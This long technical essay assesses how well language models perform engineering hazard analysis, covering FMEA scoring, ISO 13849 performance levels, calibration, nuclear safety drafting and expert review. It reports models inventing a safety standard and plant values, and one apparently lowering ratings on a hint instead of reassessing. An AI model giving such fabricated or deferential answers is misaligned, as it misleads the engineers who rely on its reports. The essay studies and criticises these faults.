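Searches for software flaws give similar results. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran 24 configurations twice and found 265 confirmed security flaws. The best configuration found 160 of them, and 38 were found by only one model. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical runs of a small model reported 243 locations in code, but only 56 appeared in all ten runs. On average, three runs covered 76% of the 243 and five covered 86%, so each extra run added less. These totals also leave out anything that no run reported.

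Pooling can recover hazards that a model produces only occasionally, or that one model emphasises and another neglects, but it also collects the models' mistakes. For example, DeepSeek's list of losses for an unmanned aircraft included the death of the aircraft's occupants.

Pooling can't supply a fact that none of the models had. If no prompt mentions that the care home's thermometer is in the outlet pipe, ten models will all leave that hazard off their lists, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Exam questions are an easier test because the answers are usually in textbooks, whereas nobody has published the position of the thermometer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found only 160 questions out of more than 12,000 that all 37 of its models got wrong.

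A better second sample comes from a source that misses different hazards, such as the home's incident log or the night staff. If the log records ten hazards and the model's list of 30 includes four of them, the capture-recapture estimate is 30 × 10 / 4 = 75, far above the 33 from rerunning the model. The estimate is rough with so few matches, since three matches would give 100 and five would give 60. It may also be too low, because hazards that have already caused incidents are often the common ones a model is most likely to list.

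## Severity and likelihood ratings without a basis

After merging duplicate hazards, analysts usually score the rest to decide which to deal with first. A language model will fill in these scores as readily as the rest of the table. But no one can confirm an occurrence rating of 7 from a drawing, and a number without a stated basis doesn't look incomplete.

### What a score refers to

Suppose a list gives the care home's scalding hazard a severity of 8 and an occurrence of 7. To interpret the 8, a reader needs the scale's written definitions, such as 8 for an injury that needs hospital treatment and 10 for a death. The reader also needs to know who is exposed, because a healthy adult can snatch a hand away from hot water but a frail resident may not be able to. The risk also depends on how the home operates. The tank overheats only when nobody runs a tap for hours, so the risk is lower in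 a home whose night staff do the laundry. Finally, the scores need supporting data, such as an incident log or maintenance records.

Occurrence scores also need a unit. If a certain thermostat sticks once in 50 years, it may never stick in a home with one tank, but a company with 200 tanks should expect four cases a year. Words can be just as unclear. In Diemert and Weber's water-heater study, ChatGPT used "unlikely" to mean "no".

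Scores can be too high or too low, which people can correct using expert judgment or maintenance records. They can also be too close together to distinguish one hazard from another, even if their average is about right. When a score comes without a reason or a range, a reader can't tell whether it is wrong.

### Hammers, window blinds and fire extinguishers

All of these faults appear in a study of consumer products by Collier, Gruss and Abrahams (2025), *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* In November 2023 they asked ChatGPT 3.5 about six types of product with a history of safety recalls: fire extinguishers, dehumidifiers, hammers, window blinds, dry-erase boards and bath toys. For each product, ChatGPT listed the failure modes, scored them in an FMEA table, suggested safeguards, and wrote guidance for designers, users and regulators.

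Thirteen product safety professionals returned 24 assessments of the results, none of which covered bath toys. They rated each part on a five-point scale from poor to excellent.

| Part of the analysis | Good or better | Poor or fair |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of the failure modes | 19 of 24 (79%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Correctness of the failure modes | 17 of 24 (71%) | 7 of 24 (29%) |
| Severity scores | 11 of 24 (46%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
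| Likelihood scores | 7 of 23 (30%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |
| Detection scores | 8 of 23 (35%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

One expert wrote that it was "not clear what data informs the numbers", and thought they made the hazards seem too severe and too common. Another thought the severity scores were good but noticed that the other ratings were bunched, with nearly every hazard rated likely and hard to detect. A third objected that a dehumidifier flooding a house got a severity of only 5. An expert who reviewed the window blinds could not see why strangulation had different severity scores in different rows.

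The experts also found most of the faults from earlier sections. One used a version of the substitution test, remarking that the text about hammers would make as much sense for a steak, a car or an airplane. Others pointed out that ChatGPT confused causes with failure modes. For instance, it listed a slippery grip as a failure mode, but a slippery grip is a possible cause of the actual failure, losing hold of the hammer. Some of the guidance repeated itself in different words. The fire extinguisher analysis left out the pressure vessel, which is so critical that outside inspectors check it regularly.

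The prompts probably caused part of the problem with the scores. Collier and colleagues named only the type of product in order to get a wide range of failures. But "hammer" covers both tack hammers and sledgehammers, and no single likelihood rating is defensible for both. A careful analyst would have asked which kind of hammer was meant or given a range.

The study has only 24 assessments, and they aren't independent because most experts did two. Even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 54% would run from about 35% to 72%, so the study doesn't establish that most professionals would reject the severity scores. The gap between 79% for completeness and 30% for likelihood is much harder to attribute to chance. The experts' comments show that they knew an AI had written the tables, and they didn't rate any human-written ones for comparison, so they might have given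 colleagues' scores poor marks too.

Collier and colleagues then gave the same prompts to ChatGPT 4, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity. Each tool found some failure modes that others missed. Only ChatGPT 4 listed the risk that a marker's cap could fly off and injure an eye. The newer tools often left some scores out of their tables. A blank is arguably better than an unfounded score of 7, because a reader can see that work remains. Perplexity also misinterpreted the request for guidance to regulators and wrote about a component inside the dehumidifier.

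Changing the prompts for ChatGPT 3.5 didn't fix the scores. When the researchers asked for a key to the scales, ChatGPT switched from ten points to five, and switched back only when pressed. It gave fires different severities in different rows. Some rows listed "None" as both the hazard and the injury but still had severities of 3 to 6, likelihoods of 5 or 6 and detection scores of 7 or 8. Multiplying those scores gives these rows risk priority numbers between 105 and 288. When asked to cite safety standards, ChatGPT invented one for claw hammers. The researchers concluded that sorting through the output was almost as much work as doing the FMEA by hand.

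### Two hazards change places

An invented example shows how bunched scores affect a risk priority number. In one of the care home's hazards, the relief valve seizes and the tank bursts. An engineer gives this a severity of 9 because it could kill someone, an occurrence of 2 because such valves rarely seize, and a detection score of 3 because staff test the valve every month. In the other, a pump seal leaks and a resident slips on the wet floor. The engineer scores this 5, 6 and 4. A model that tends to answer 7 scores these hazards differently.

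| Hazard | Engineer's scores | Model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| The tank bursts | 9 × 2 × 3 = 54 | 9 × 7 × 7 = 441 |
| A resident slips on leaked water | 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 | 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 |

The model's scores reverse the ranking, multiplying the first number by about 8 and the second by about 3. Both hazards now have the same occurrence and detection scores, so only severity affects their order. The ratio of 441 to 343 is the ratio of the severity scores, 9 to 7. The calculation no longer reflects the monthly valve test or the record of leaking seals, so the home may spend its money in the wrong place.

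A reasonable objection to the risk priority number itself is that the tank should come first anyway, because a burst can kill. The scores are ordinal, meaning that they give an order but not the distance between ranks. Multiplying them treats a severity of 9 as exactly 1.8 times as bad as a 5, which nothing in the scale supports. If the home judged a death to be 100 times as bad as a fall, and used 100 and 1 in place of 9 and 5, the engineer's own figures would become 600 and 24 and the tank would come first. Very different hazards can also tie, since 10 × 2 × 3 and 3 × 4 × 5 both equal 60.

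*AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of the field, describes alternatives based on fuzzy logic, in which a score can belong partly to two neighbouring categories. These need hand-tuned rules and don't scale well. The review also credits machine learning with making scores less subjective and more consistent. Consistency is useful, but it doesn't show that the scores are right, because a model that gave every hazard a 7 would also be consistent.

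The engineer gives a reason for each number, so a colleague can dispute it or estimate a range for it, which isn't possible with a bare 7. If the leak's occurrence rating could be anything from 4 to 8, its risk priority number is between 80 and 160. If the tank's could be 1 to 3, its number is between 27 and 81. The ranges barely overlap, so under this method the leak still ranks first in nearly every case.

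### A useful order at the wrong level

Scores can be wrong on average and still put hazards in a sensible order. Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, compared five models with 50 technology and security professionals. Each model and professional was given a fictional supplier's answers to 18 questions about its cybersecurity, such as whether it keeps an inventory of its software, and rated the risk of each answer from 0 (low) to 10 (high). The professionals' ratings averaged 3.60 and the models' 1.94, but the two sets of averages tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.81 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship).

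A correlation doesn't measure the level of the scores, which matters when someone sets a threshold. If a company investigated every answer rated 3 or more, it would investigate 17 of the 18 using the professionals' average ratings, but only two using Claude Opus 4.1's. Claude also averaged exactly 1.0 over five runs on six of the answers, so its scores can't be used to rank those six.

Pinto and colleagues' data support the claim that the models give lower ratings than people do, but not their stronger conclusion that the models underestimate risk. The scale defined only its two ends, and there was no record of actual breaches to check the ratings against. The professionals also disagreed among themselves. The standard deviation of their ratings was 2.44, larger than the 1.66-point gap between their average and the models'. Less experienced professionals averaged 3.12, which was statistically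 indistinguishable from ChatGPT 5's 2.92.

On another task, models rated severity too high. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) used two models to rate the severity of errors in other models' answers, and had one human expert rate 100 of the same answers. At one of the study's cut-offs for a severe error, the published rates imply that the models flagged 11 answers and the expert flagged two. The models' 11 included both of the expert's, so the reported sensitivity of 100% rests on two cases. The paper's claim that the over-rating doesn't affect its ranking of the tested models is doubtful, because the share of over-rated answers ranged from 15% to 55% depending on which model wrote them.

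Together, the two studies suggest that there is no standard correction, although grading errors is different from rating hazards. An analyst who added two points to every score would improve some lists and make others worse.

### Three questions about a machine

Machine builders use a method that makes vague ratings less likely. Under the international standard ISO 13849-1, an analyst decides whether the injury from a hazard would be slight or serious, whether people are exposed to it seldom or frequently, and whether they can avoid the harm under some conditions or hardly ever. The analyst then uses a chart called a risk graph to convert these answers into a Required Performance Level from a to e, with e the strictest and most expensive. The level sets how dependable the protective control must be.

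| Injury and exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|
| Slight, seldom | a | b |
| Slight, frequent | b | c |
| Serious, seldom | c | d |
| Serious, frequent | d | e |

Changing the answer on exposure or avoidance moves the result by one level, and changing the answer on severity moves it by two.

A 2025 benchmark tested how well six reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, assign these levels. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, o3-mini, o4-mini, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-Reasoner. They rated 100 hazards described in the standard's terms and 100 that a safety engineer had written in everyday language, such as "hands inside a nip area during setup".

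On the standard wording, accuracy depended mostly on whether the prompt included the rules of the risk graph. With the rules, all six models scored about 99% or better. With only the hazard description, o3-mini scored 45%. When the prompt told models to reason step by step but left out the rules, scores ranged from 40% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 99% for GPT-5-mini.

The engineer's wording was harder. Without the rules, several models fell to around 55% or 60%. Including the rules recovered most of the loss, and Claude and DeepSeek scored above 0.9 on a weighted F1 measure. With similar past cases added to the rules, Claude and GPT-5-mini stayed above 95% accuracy, but DeepSeek averaged about 72% and o3-mini less than 75%.

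The descriptions in standard wording already state how serious the injury is, how often people are exposed and whether they can avoid it, so a model with the rules only has to look up the answer. This is useful clerical work, but the 99% doesn't show that a model could judge from a machine's layout whether an operator would have time to get out of the way. The engineer's descriptions come closer to testing this, but one person wrote all of them.

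Results also shifted by 3 to 5% between identical runs, even though the benchmark set randomness to zero wherever the provider allowed it. A hazard near the boundary between two levels could therefore get a different level in another run.

With past cases in the prompt, the most common error was overstating how hard a hazard is to avoid. One scenario involved frequent exposure to noise that causes reversible hearing loss, and its correct level was b. The past cases included the phrase "scarcely possible". When also told to reason step by step, DeepSeek decided that workers could scarcely avoid the harm because they might not wear ear protection consistently, and it raised the level to c. But the standard judges avoidance by the task itself, including the machine's speed and how much warning workers get, not by whether they wear protective equipment.

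A model can also give the correct level for faulty reasons. In one summary of o3-mini's reasoning, the injury is serious, exposure is seldom and avoidance is possible. The graph gives c for that combination, but the model answered d, which matched the reference answer.

### How sure is the model?

An analyst can prompt a model for a confidence level with each rating. This helps only if the model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that ratings given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The Brier score measures this as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) over all the questions, so a lower score is better.

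ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Someone who guessed at random and always claimed 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer at 0.105. Five of the models did worse than the honest guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst at 0.367.

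Models that state the same confidence can differ in accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models read values from images of charts and tables. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, giving 89% confidence and getting 97% right.

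Harder questions can produce much larger gaps. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of resolving 87 open problems in geometry. Its estimates averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, which is impressive for open problems but far below the forecast. The model had picked the problems itself, keeping only those it gave at least a 50% chance, and such selection tends to favour overestimates.

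As with the cybersecurity ratings, the ranking of the estimates was more useful than their values. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given a 75% chance or more, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use the estimates to decide which problems to try first, but shouldn't expect the model to solve 54 of them.

Training can improve calibration. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 52 percentage points before training and by less than 5 afterwards, while its accuracy hardly changed. The model must also have learned to some extent which of its answers were wrong, because its Brier score after training was 0.166 (lower is better). It was right about 36% of the time, so giving every answer 36% confidence would have scored about 0.23.

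This kind of training and testing depends on knowing the right answers. A hazard expected once in 10,000 years will almost certainly not occur while anyone is checking the forecast. The care home could test a model's occurrence scores on frequent events, such as leaking pump seals, for which it has maintenance records. Good results would give only a little reassurance about rare hazards, because those often have different causes.

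Confidence in a rating is also separate from the likelihood of the hazard. A model can assign 90% confidence, or only 30%, to an estimate that a valve seizes once in 100 years. An FMEA table has an occurrence column for the failure rate but usually has nowhere to record confidence in that rate.

### Changing one fact

A reviewer who doubts a score can ask what fact would change it. For the scalding hazard, a useful answer might be that the occurrence score would drop from 7 to 3 if a pump kept water moving past the thermometer all night. The reviewer can then check whether there is such a pump. An answer such as "better maintenance" is less useful because it could be given for any score.

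A model can give a sensible reason that had no effect on its score, so the next step is to change the fact the reason cites and see whether the score changes. As in the earlier test for generic hazards, the model is run repeatedly on each of two descriptions that differ only in that fact. It helps to write down the expected result beforehand.

| Change to the description | Severity | Occurrence | Detection |
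|---|---|---|---|
| The residents are healthy adults instead of frail ones | Falls | Same | Same |
| A pump keeps water moving past the thermometer overnight | Same | Falls | Same |
| An alarm sounds in the staff room when the tank overheats | Same | Same | Falls |
| The tank is green instead of white | Same | Same | Same |

The last row is a control. If changing the tank's colour moves a score as much as changing the alarm does, the change in score is meaningless. The rows where ChatGPT 3.5 gave "None" as the injury would have failed a simple version of this test, because their severity should have been at the bottom of the scale. DeepSeek's noise rating fails the control because wording from other cases changed it.

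A score that passes the test may still be wrong. A model could lower the occurrence score from 9 to 8 when the pump goes in, although the engineer's records support a drop from 4 to 1. The test shows that the score depends on the right fact, but the reviewer still needs a defined scale and some data to set the number. Without data, the honest entry is a range with the reason for it, or a blank with the name of the person who will find out.

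## Whether stronger models and fuller system descriptions cure the problem

Much of the evidence comes from old models. Diemert and Weber tested the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, Collier and colleagues mostly used ChatGPT 3.5, Clegg and colleagues used GPT-4, and Raeisdanaei and colleagues used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. An engineer can't assume a current model would make the same errors at the same rate.

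The newest models in any published hazard-analysis benchmark appear to be the nine that Wu and colleagues reported on in September 2026, which include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. No published study seems to have tested GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 on hazard analysis.

Older models also stay in use after newer ones are released. Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, describe a trial at Idaho National Laboratory, where the government cloud service allowed only GPT-4-series models. The team was therefore using GPT-4o in February 2026, 21 months after its release, although GPT-5.2 was already on general sale. Findings about older models may still describe the tools available to regulated industries.

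### One nuclear chapter, three models

The laboratory's National Reactor Innovation Center has a test building called DOME for experimental reactors of up to 20 megawatts. Sinha Roy and colleagues had GPT-4o write the opening chapter of a preliminary safety analysis for DOME with a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor inside. A Microsoft tool split the design documents, calculations and an existing FMEA into chunks and gave GPT-4o the ones that seemed relevant to each section. The chapter describes the plant and outlines the safety case. Hazard analysts depend on such descriptions, although the chapter isn't itself a hazard list, and GPT-4o made familiar errors in it.

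Nuclear safety analysts then reviewed the chapter. It gave the reactor's power as 600 megawatts, 30 times DOME's limit, an error one reviewer attributed to generalising from larger gas-cooled reactors. It also described boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which belong to other reactor types. Some sections only summarised what they should have contained. The reviewers still considered the draft a useful start and estimated that it would halve the writing time.

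The team also gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the prompt for one section, on the plant's major structures, and scored all three results from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| Measure | GPT-4o in Microsoft's tool | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical meaning and units | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
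| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

The design document limits leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres a second. Both newer models, Claude and GPT-5.2, gave this figure, but GPT-4o gave 10,500, which appears in none of the sources. GPT-4o wrote about the cooling system in general terms, while Claude described its four subsystems with values for each. GPT-5.2 got its facts right but left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency.

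This is the most direct evidence that newer models write less generic and more accurate safety text, though it covers only one section. The comparison also changes both the model and the software, because GPT-4o worked through Microsoft's retrieval software and the other two ran in their own chatbots. Some of GPT-4o's errors may have come from the chunks of text it received.

Even Claude's perfect score needs careful interpretation, because a model can summarise its sources faithfully and still pass on a discrepancy that the analysis should have caught. Claude's text says the protection system uses "2-out-of-4" voting, meaning that any two of four channels can trigger a shutdown, but it lists only three channels, A, B and C. The design documents may contain the same mismatch, or the fourth channel may be somewhere else. This matters to a hazard analyst because a system with four channels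 can lose two and still shut the reactor down, while one with three can lose only one.

### Good knowledge of reactors, poor use of the method

Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, tested Claude Opus 4.1 on human reliability analysis, which examines how operators might fail at a task. They supplied no plant data and asked for two accident scenarios in which a steam generator tube ruptures, one straightforward and the other with equipment failures and a short-staffed crew. Claude then analysed its own scenarios using IDHEAS-ECA, a method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and two experts in the method reviewed the analysis.

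The scenarios were technically coherent. In one, a valve sticks open and the control room shows the indications real operators would see. But two of the pressure settings, 1,865 and 585 psi, may come from different plant designs, so the scenario could describe a plant that doesn't exist even if each value is realistic on its own.

The analysis was weaker. It skipped the method's opening narrative, timeline and task analysis, borrowed terms from other methods, and named "dominant failure modes" before anyone had calculated a probability. Kaya and colleagues found a related problem with ChatGPT and Gemini, which didn't build on their earlier steps. A copy of the method's manual might have helped, although ChatGPT still broke STPA's rules after Thomas gave it the *STPA Handbook*.

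Claude listed six human failure events. According to the experts, analysts usually treat cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure as one event, because operators alternate between the two and each affects the other. Two more of the six were already part of that event, so the list contained only three distinct events. Splitting one event into four made the list longer and separated actions whose interaction matters.

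### The five faults in newer models

Generic text has decreased the most, at least when a model receives the design documents. The output depends on retrieval settings as well as the model. When Sinha Roy and colleagues accepted retrieved chunks with relevance as low as 20%, GPT-4o added features that most nuclear sites have, such as decontamination facilities. At 40% it cited particular calculations and pressure ranges. At 100% it left out the wind and snow loads that it had included at 80%. The team produced only one text for most settings, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

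A larger model doesn't always use more of the local detail. In Wu and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 scored 0.200 for matching the engineers' causal chain and driving situation, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.197. Both scores equal about 1.8 on the grading model's five-point scale. Models show a similar limit in laboratory safety. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* tested 19 models with 765 multiple-choice questions and 3,128 open-ended tasks based on 404 laboratory scenarios, and none exceeded 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. Commercial models did well on the multiple-choice questions but had no clear advantage on the open-ended tasks, which are closer to writing a hazard list.

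The evidence of improvement is weakest for missing interactions. Claude Opus 4.1 split up actions that affect each other, and 2026 models still score low on causal chains. Wrong causes have probably become rarer in small, fully specified problems, since newer models solved all of Rychkov and colleagues' fault-tree examples on the first attempt. Sinha Roy and colleagues' comparison also suggests that newer models invent fewer values. It is harder to notice that a model has described a plant assembled from parts of several real ones than that it has made up a component.

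Repetition depends partly on how much text the software gives the model at a time. With chunks of 2,400 tokens, GPT-4o repeated its description of the reactor building almost word for word, while chunks of 600 tokens produced its densest technical text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer model, still filled all 156 of its slots in the hazard-analysis tool described earlier.

Language models still produce poor ratings. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* lists inconsistent severity, occurrence and detection scores among their main limitations. Wu and colleagues scored integrity levels with macro-F1, which averages the F1 score across levels so that rare levels count as much as common ones. The best result was 0.261 out of 1.

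Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made the most dangerous error more common. The share of cases needing level A, B or C that were wrongly given no special integrity level rose from 14.9% without written reasoning to 41.0% with it. For level C, the strictest in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Yet the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-122B, went up from 24% to 53%. Many of the cases need no special level, so a model can probably gain accuracy by giving that answer more often. A company that chose its prompt by accuracy alone could choose one that underrates serious hazards.

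### Missing facts and unused facts

Fuller descriptions can help only if missing facts were the problem, and a longer document would not fix two of the gaps in the nuclear chapter. The chapter lacked the reactor's shutdown margin because nobody had finalised that figure, so the engineers would need to settle the design first. It also lacked values from tables and diagrams. These were in the documents but never reached GPT-4o because the retrieval software could read only text, so filling that gap would require software that can read them.

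Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, tested what happens when every relevant reading is in a short prompt. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, received sensor readings from a building along with the safety limit for each. In 20 of the 60 scenarios, several readings were high but none exceeded its limit. Occupational hygienists judge combined exposure by adding up the fractions:

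E = C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … + Cₙ/Lₙ

where C is a reading and L is its limit. A total above 1 is a cause for concern. In one example, carbon monoxide is at 56 ppm (limit 70), carbon dioxide at 1,640 ppm (limit 2,000), fine dust at 44 µg/m³ (limit 55) and organic vapours at 810 ppb (limit 1,000). The sum is 0.80 + 0.82 + 0.80 + 0.81 = 3.23. The models typically listed each reading as within its safe range and concluded that the room was safe. When a single reading was over its limit, they noticed almost every time.

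The result fits the part-by-part habit described earlier, but the benchmark overstates it. The formula is meant for substances with similar effects on the body, and dust and carbon monoxide do different kinds of harm. Iqbal recommends that a certified hygienist check the expected answers. Hazard classification was also scored so strictly that Gemini got only 0.017 even when one reading was over its limit. The scores for recommended actions are more informative. Gemini's fell from 0.769 with one excessive reading to 0.167 with several high ones. DeepSeek's fell only from 0.764 to 0.592, so at least one model often recommended precautions.

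Adding the formula to the prompt would show whether the models could do the calculation once reminded of it. Iqbal leaves that kind of test to future work, but *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) tried something similar with questions about images that contain hidden dangers. Without guidance, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recognise the hazard in 29.7% of cases. The much smaller Gemma 3 12B failed in only 2.9% when given a written safety policy for the type of danger involved. The policy didn't describe the image, so Gemma must have been able to recognise most of the hazards. But the policy narrowed the search to one type of hazard, and an engineer who already knows which type to ask about has done part of the analysis.

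In one of two studies that varied the system description, Qi and colleagues found that a more detailed control diagram made no significant difference. That finding rests on only five control actions at the simplest level and 30 at the most complex. The most complex diagrams produced an average of 0.33 more correct unsafe control actions per command, with a confidence interval from 2.1 fewer to 2.8 more, a range that could easily include a useful improvement.

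*Who Analyses the Analyser?* compared three descriptions of the same system. A keyword scan for eight safety topics found four in the analysis from the 66-word description, only three in the one from the 227-word description, and all eight in the one from the 490-word description. The longest description also produced the most text for the scan to search. The shortest description did not mention that several models vote on the results, and its analysis missed the topic of voting.

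### People and ChatGPT together

The best case for using these models comes from Qi and colleagues, who compared ChatGPT's analyses of the emergency brake and the electricity system with those published by experts. When the researchers named only the system and the method, ChatGPT found some new unsafe control actions but missed some of the experts'. When they prompted it through each step of the method, it found everything in the published analyses and more, even when nobody questioned its answers. It found the most when experts reviewed each answer before writing the next prompt.

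An early ChatGPT helped to fill gaps in published analyses that experts had produced, which is a substantial result, and newer models may well do better. However, the experts who reviewed its answers also put in extra time, so a fair comparison would give a second team of experts the same hours without ChatGPT. The published analyses may also have been in ChatGPT's training data, which would make it easier for ChatGPT to match them than to analyse a new system.

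Better prompting involved a trade-off between accuracy and coverage. Qi and colleagues asked about 38 control actions in three ways. Common prompt advice, such as giving ChatGPT a role and an output format, produced 1.3 more correct unsafe control actions per command than a plain question, but the difference could be due to chance. A prompt built from STPA's own template raised the share of correct entries by 9 percentage points over the plain question, but produced 1.5 fewer correct entries per command than the common advice. This is a poor trade if omitting an unsafe control action does more harm than including a false one.

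Two papers for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium also treat the model as an assistant. *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) used multi-step prompts, worked examples and written reasoning to analyse a portable system for producing drinking water. System experts then judged the coverage, accuracy and usefulness of the results. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models* (Seldon, 2025) compared model-written hazard analyses and safety requirements with those of experienced engineers. Seldon sees promise in using models for documentation and knowledge transfer, but not for replacing the engineers. Neither abstract names a model or gives an error rate, so the abstracts don't show whether the faults are becoming less common.

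Liang and Sin, at the Technical University of Denmark, likewise want their HAZOP workflow to produce drafts that leave experts more time for critical review. It produced 200 rows in 20 minutes, or one every six seconds. An expert who spent two minutes checking each row would need six hours and 40 minutes. If only 19% to 37% of the rows were valid, as with the scenarios in Lee and colleagues' study, the expert would reject 126 to 162 of them. Any time saved therefore depends much more on the draft's accuracy than on how fast the model writes it.

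### Did the model improve or follow the expert?

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, but was responding to small, unintended movements by its questioners. It did badly when they didn't know the answer. In *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, Iyenghar (2025) considers whether ChatGPT may similarly depend on cues from its users, using GPT-4-Turbo to analyse a motorised gate, a driverless transport vehicle, a weaving machine and a printing press. The reference answers were published performance levels, from a to e.

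ChatGPT's initial accuracy averaged 85%, and after expert feedback it agreed completely with the reference. However, under Iyenghar's procedure, experts compared each answer with the reference and gave feedback on the differences until everything matched, so the process could end only in complete agreement, whether or not the model had learned anything.

The first prompts also contained some of the reference answers. The gate prompt included an instruction to focus on crushing and shearing, the two reference hazards, and suggested pressure-sensitive edges as a safeguard. The printing press prompt listed all three reference safeguards. Iyenghar reports a correlation of 0.85 between first-prompt length and accuracy, but that figure comes from four machines, and the printing press prompt was the longest.

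The second round of prompts asked ChatGPT to reassess each machine after adding protective measures and to summarise how the levels had changed. Of the seven ratings for which the study gives a reference level, ChatGPT had six right before this round and five right after it. It lowered three ratings from d to c. The change was correct for the gate but wrong for the transport vehicle and the printing press, and experts had to restore the vehicle's level to d. The changes look more like a response to the suggestion that ratings should fall than a fresh assessment of each machine.

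A better experiment would have the experts challenge correct and wrong ratings in the same words. Suppose that 17 of 20 ratings are right, and that one model checks its reasoning properly while another changes any rating an expert questions. For simplicity, assume that changing a wrong rating always corrects it.

| Ratings the expert challenges | Right afterwards if the model checks | Right afterwards if the model gives way |
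|---|---|---|
| Only the 3 wrong ones | 20 | 20 |
| All 20 | 20 | 3 |

Challenging only the errors can't distinguish the two models, because both end with a perfect score. Another control would have ChatGPT rate a similar gate on a new machine later in the same conversation, without hints. If feedback on the first gate taught it something general, it should rate the new one correctly. The researchers should also fix the number of rounds in advance.

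The collaboration still had value. The experts rated the results highly, and ChatGPT suggested hazards that were not in the reference, such as flying debris from the printing press. Iyenghar estimates that the work on the gate took 30 minutes instead of an hour. But the final 100% measures the experts and ChatGPT together, and the experts already had the answers. With a new machine, they would have no reference level to steer towards.

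### What a tool can check about itself

If experts are scarce, software might do some of the checking. In July 2026, *Who Analyses the Analyser?* reported that the developers of an STPA tool had applied it to itself, treating the language model, the checking software and the engineer as controllers. They identified hazards such as an unlogged model call and a report emailed with unresolved errors. They turned these into eight rules for running the tool, alongside 21 principles for writing the analysis.

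The developers tested the 21 principles on 20 requests meant to provoke faults such as invented citations and overconfidence, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. The average rose from 1.03 without the principles to 1.85 with them, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. Detailed instructions can evidently reduce some faults, although the same developers wrote the principles, the requests and the scoring rules.

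The self-analysis is weaker evidence because all four models had the eight operating rules in their prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together rediscovered all eight, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini found three, which suggests that stronger models do better. But the GPT-4o pair found six in the same test when the prompt contained no rules. Like the hints in Iyenghar's prompts, the supplied rules make it hard to tell whether a model is analyzing or repeating its prompt.

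The tool's automatic checks do establish some useful things.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A log with a digital fingerprint of each prompt and reply | Whether a saved prompt or reply matches the original | Whether the reply is true |
| Four slots for every command | The tool has considered each listed command | Commands missing from the control diagram |
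| Links between entries | Each unsafe action leads to a hazard and a loss | Hazards that nobody wrote down |
| A search for vague words | The requirement avoids words such as "adequate" | Whether its limits are safe |
| A list of known standards | The cited standard is on the list | Whether the design meets it |

Logging can also expose gaps in the analysis. In one test, eight of DeepSeek's answers broke off partway, and the tool recorded those slots as not applicable. A reader of the finished table might think the model had ruled them out, but the log shows that the answers were incomplete. The developers acknowledge that the tool can miss hazards or misjudge severity, and that practising safety engineers haven't yet scored its analyses.

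More checks of this kind won't prove that a list is complete. Two care homes could have identical written descriptions even though only one has its thermometer in the outlet pipe. The tool can produce the same list for both, and any automatic check that passes the list for one home will pass it for the other. A stronger model might list the thermometer's position as a question to ask, which would be an improvement, but the answer has to come from outside the description, such as from a photograph of the pipework.

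## Why reviewers overlook what is missing

The engineer who reviews the care home's list may well know that the thermometer sits in the outlet pipe. But they can add the missing hazard only if they think of the thermometer's position while reading sixty rows about other things.

A reviewer checking a hazard list can see from each row what to check, and is finished after the last one. Searching for missing hazards is a different task with no natural end. A reviewer may spend an hour walking along the pipework or asking the night staff what the system does at 3 a.m. without finding any.

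In practice, the same person often does both in one sitting, with one document. An engineer who has spent two hours correcting sixty rows will probably feel that they have reviewed the hot-water system's hazards, even if they considered only the hazards already on the list.

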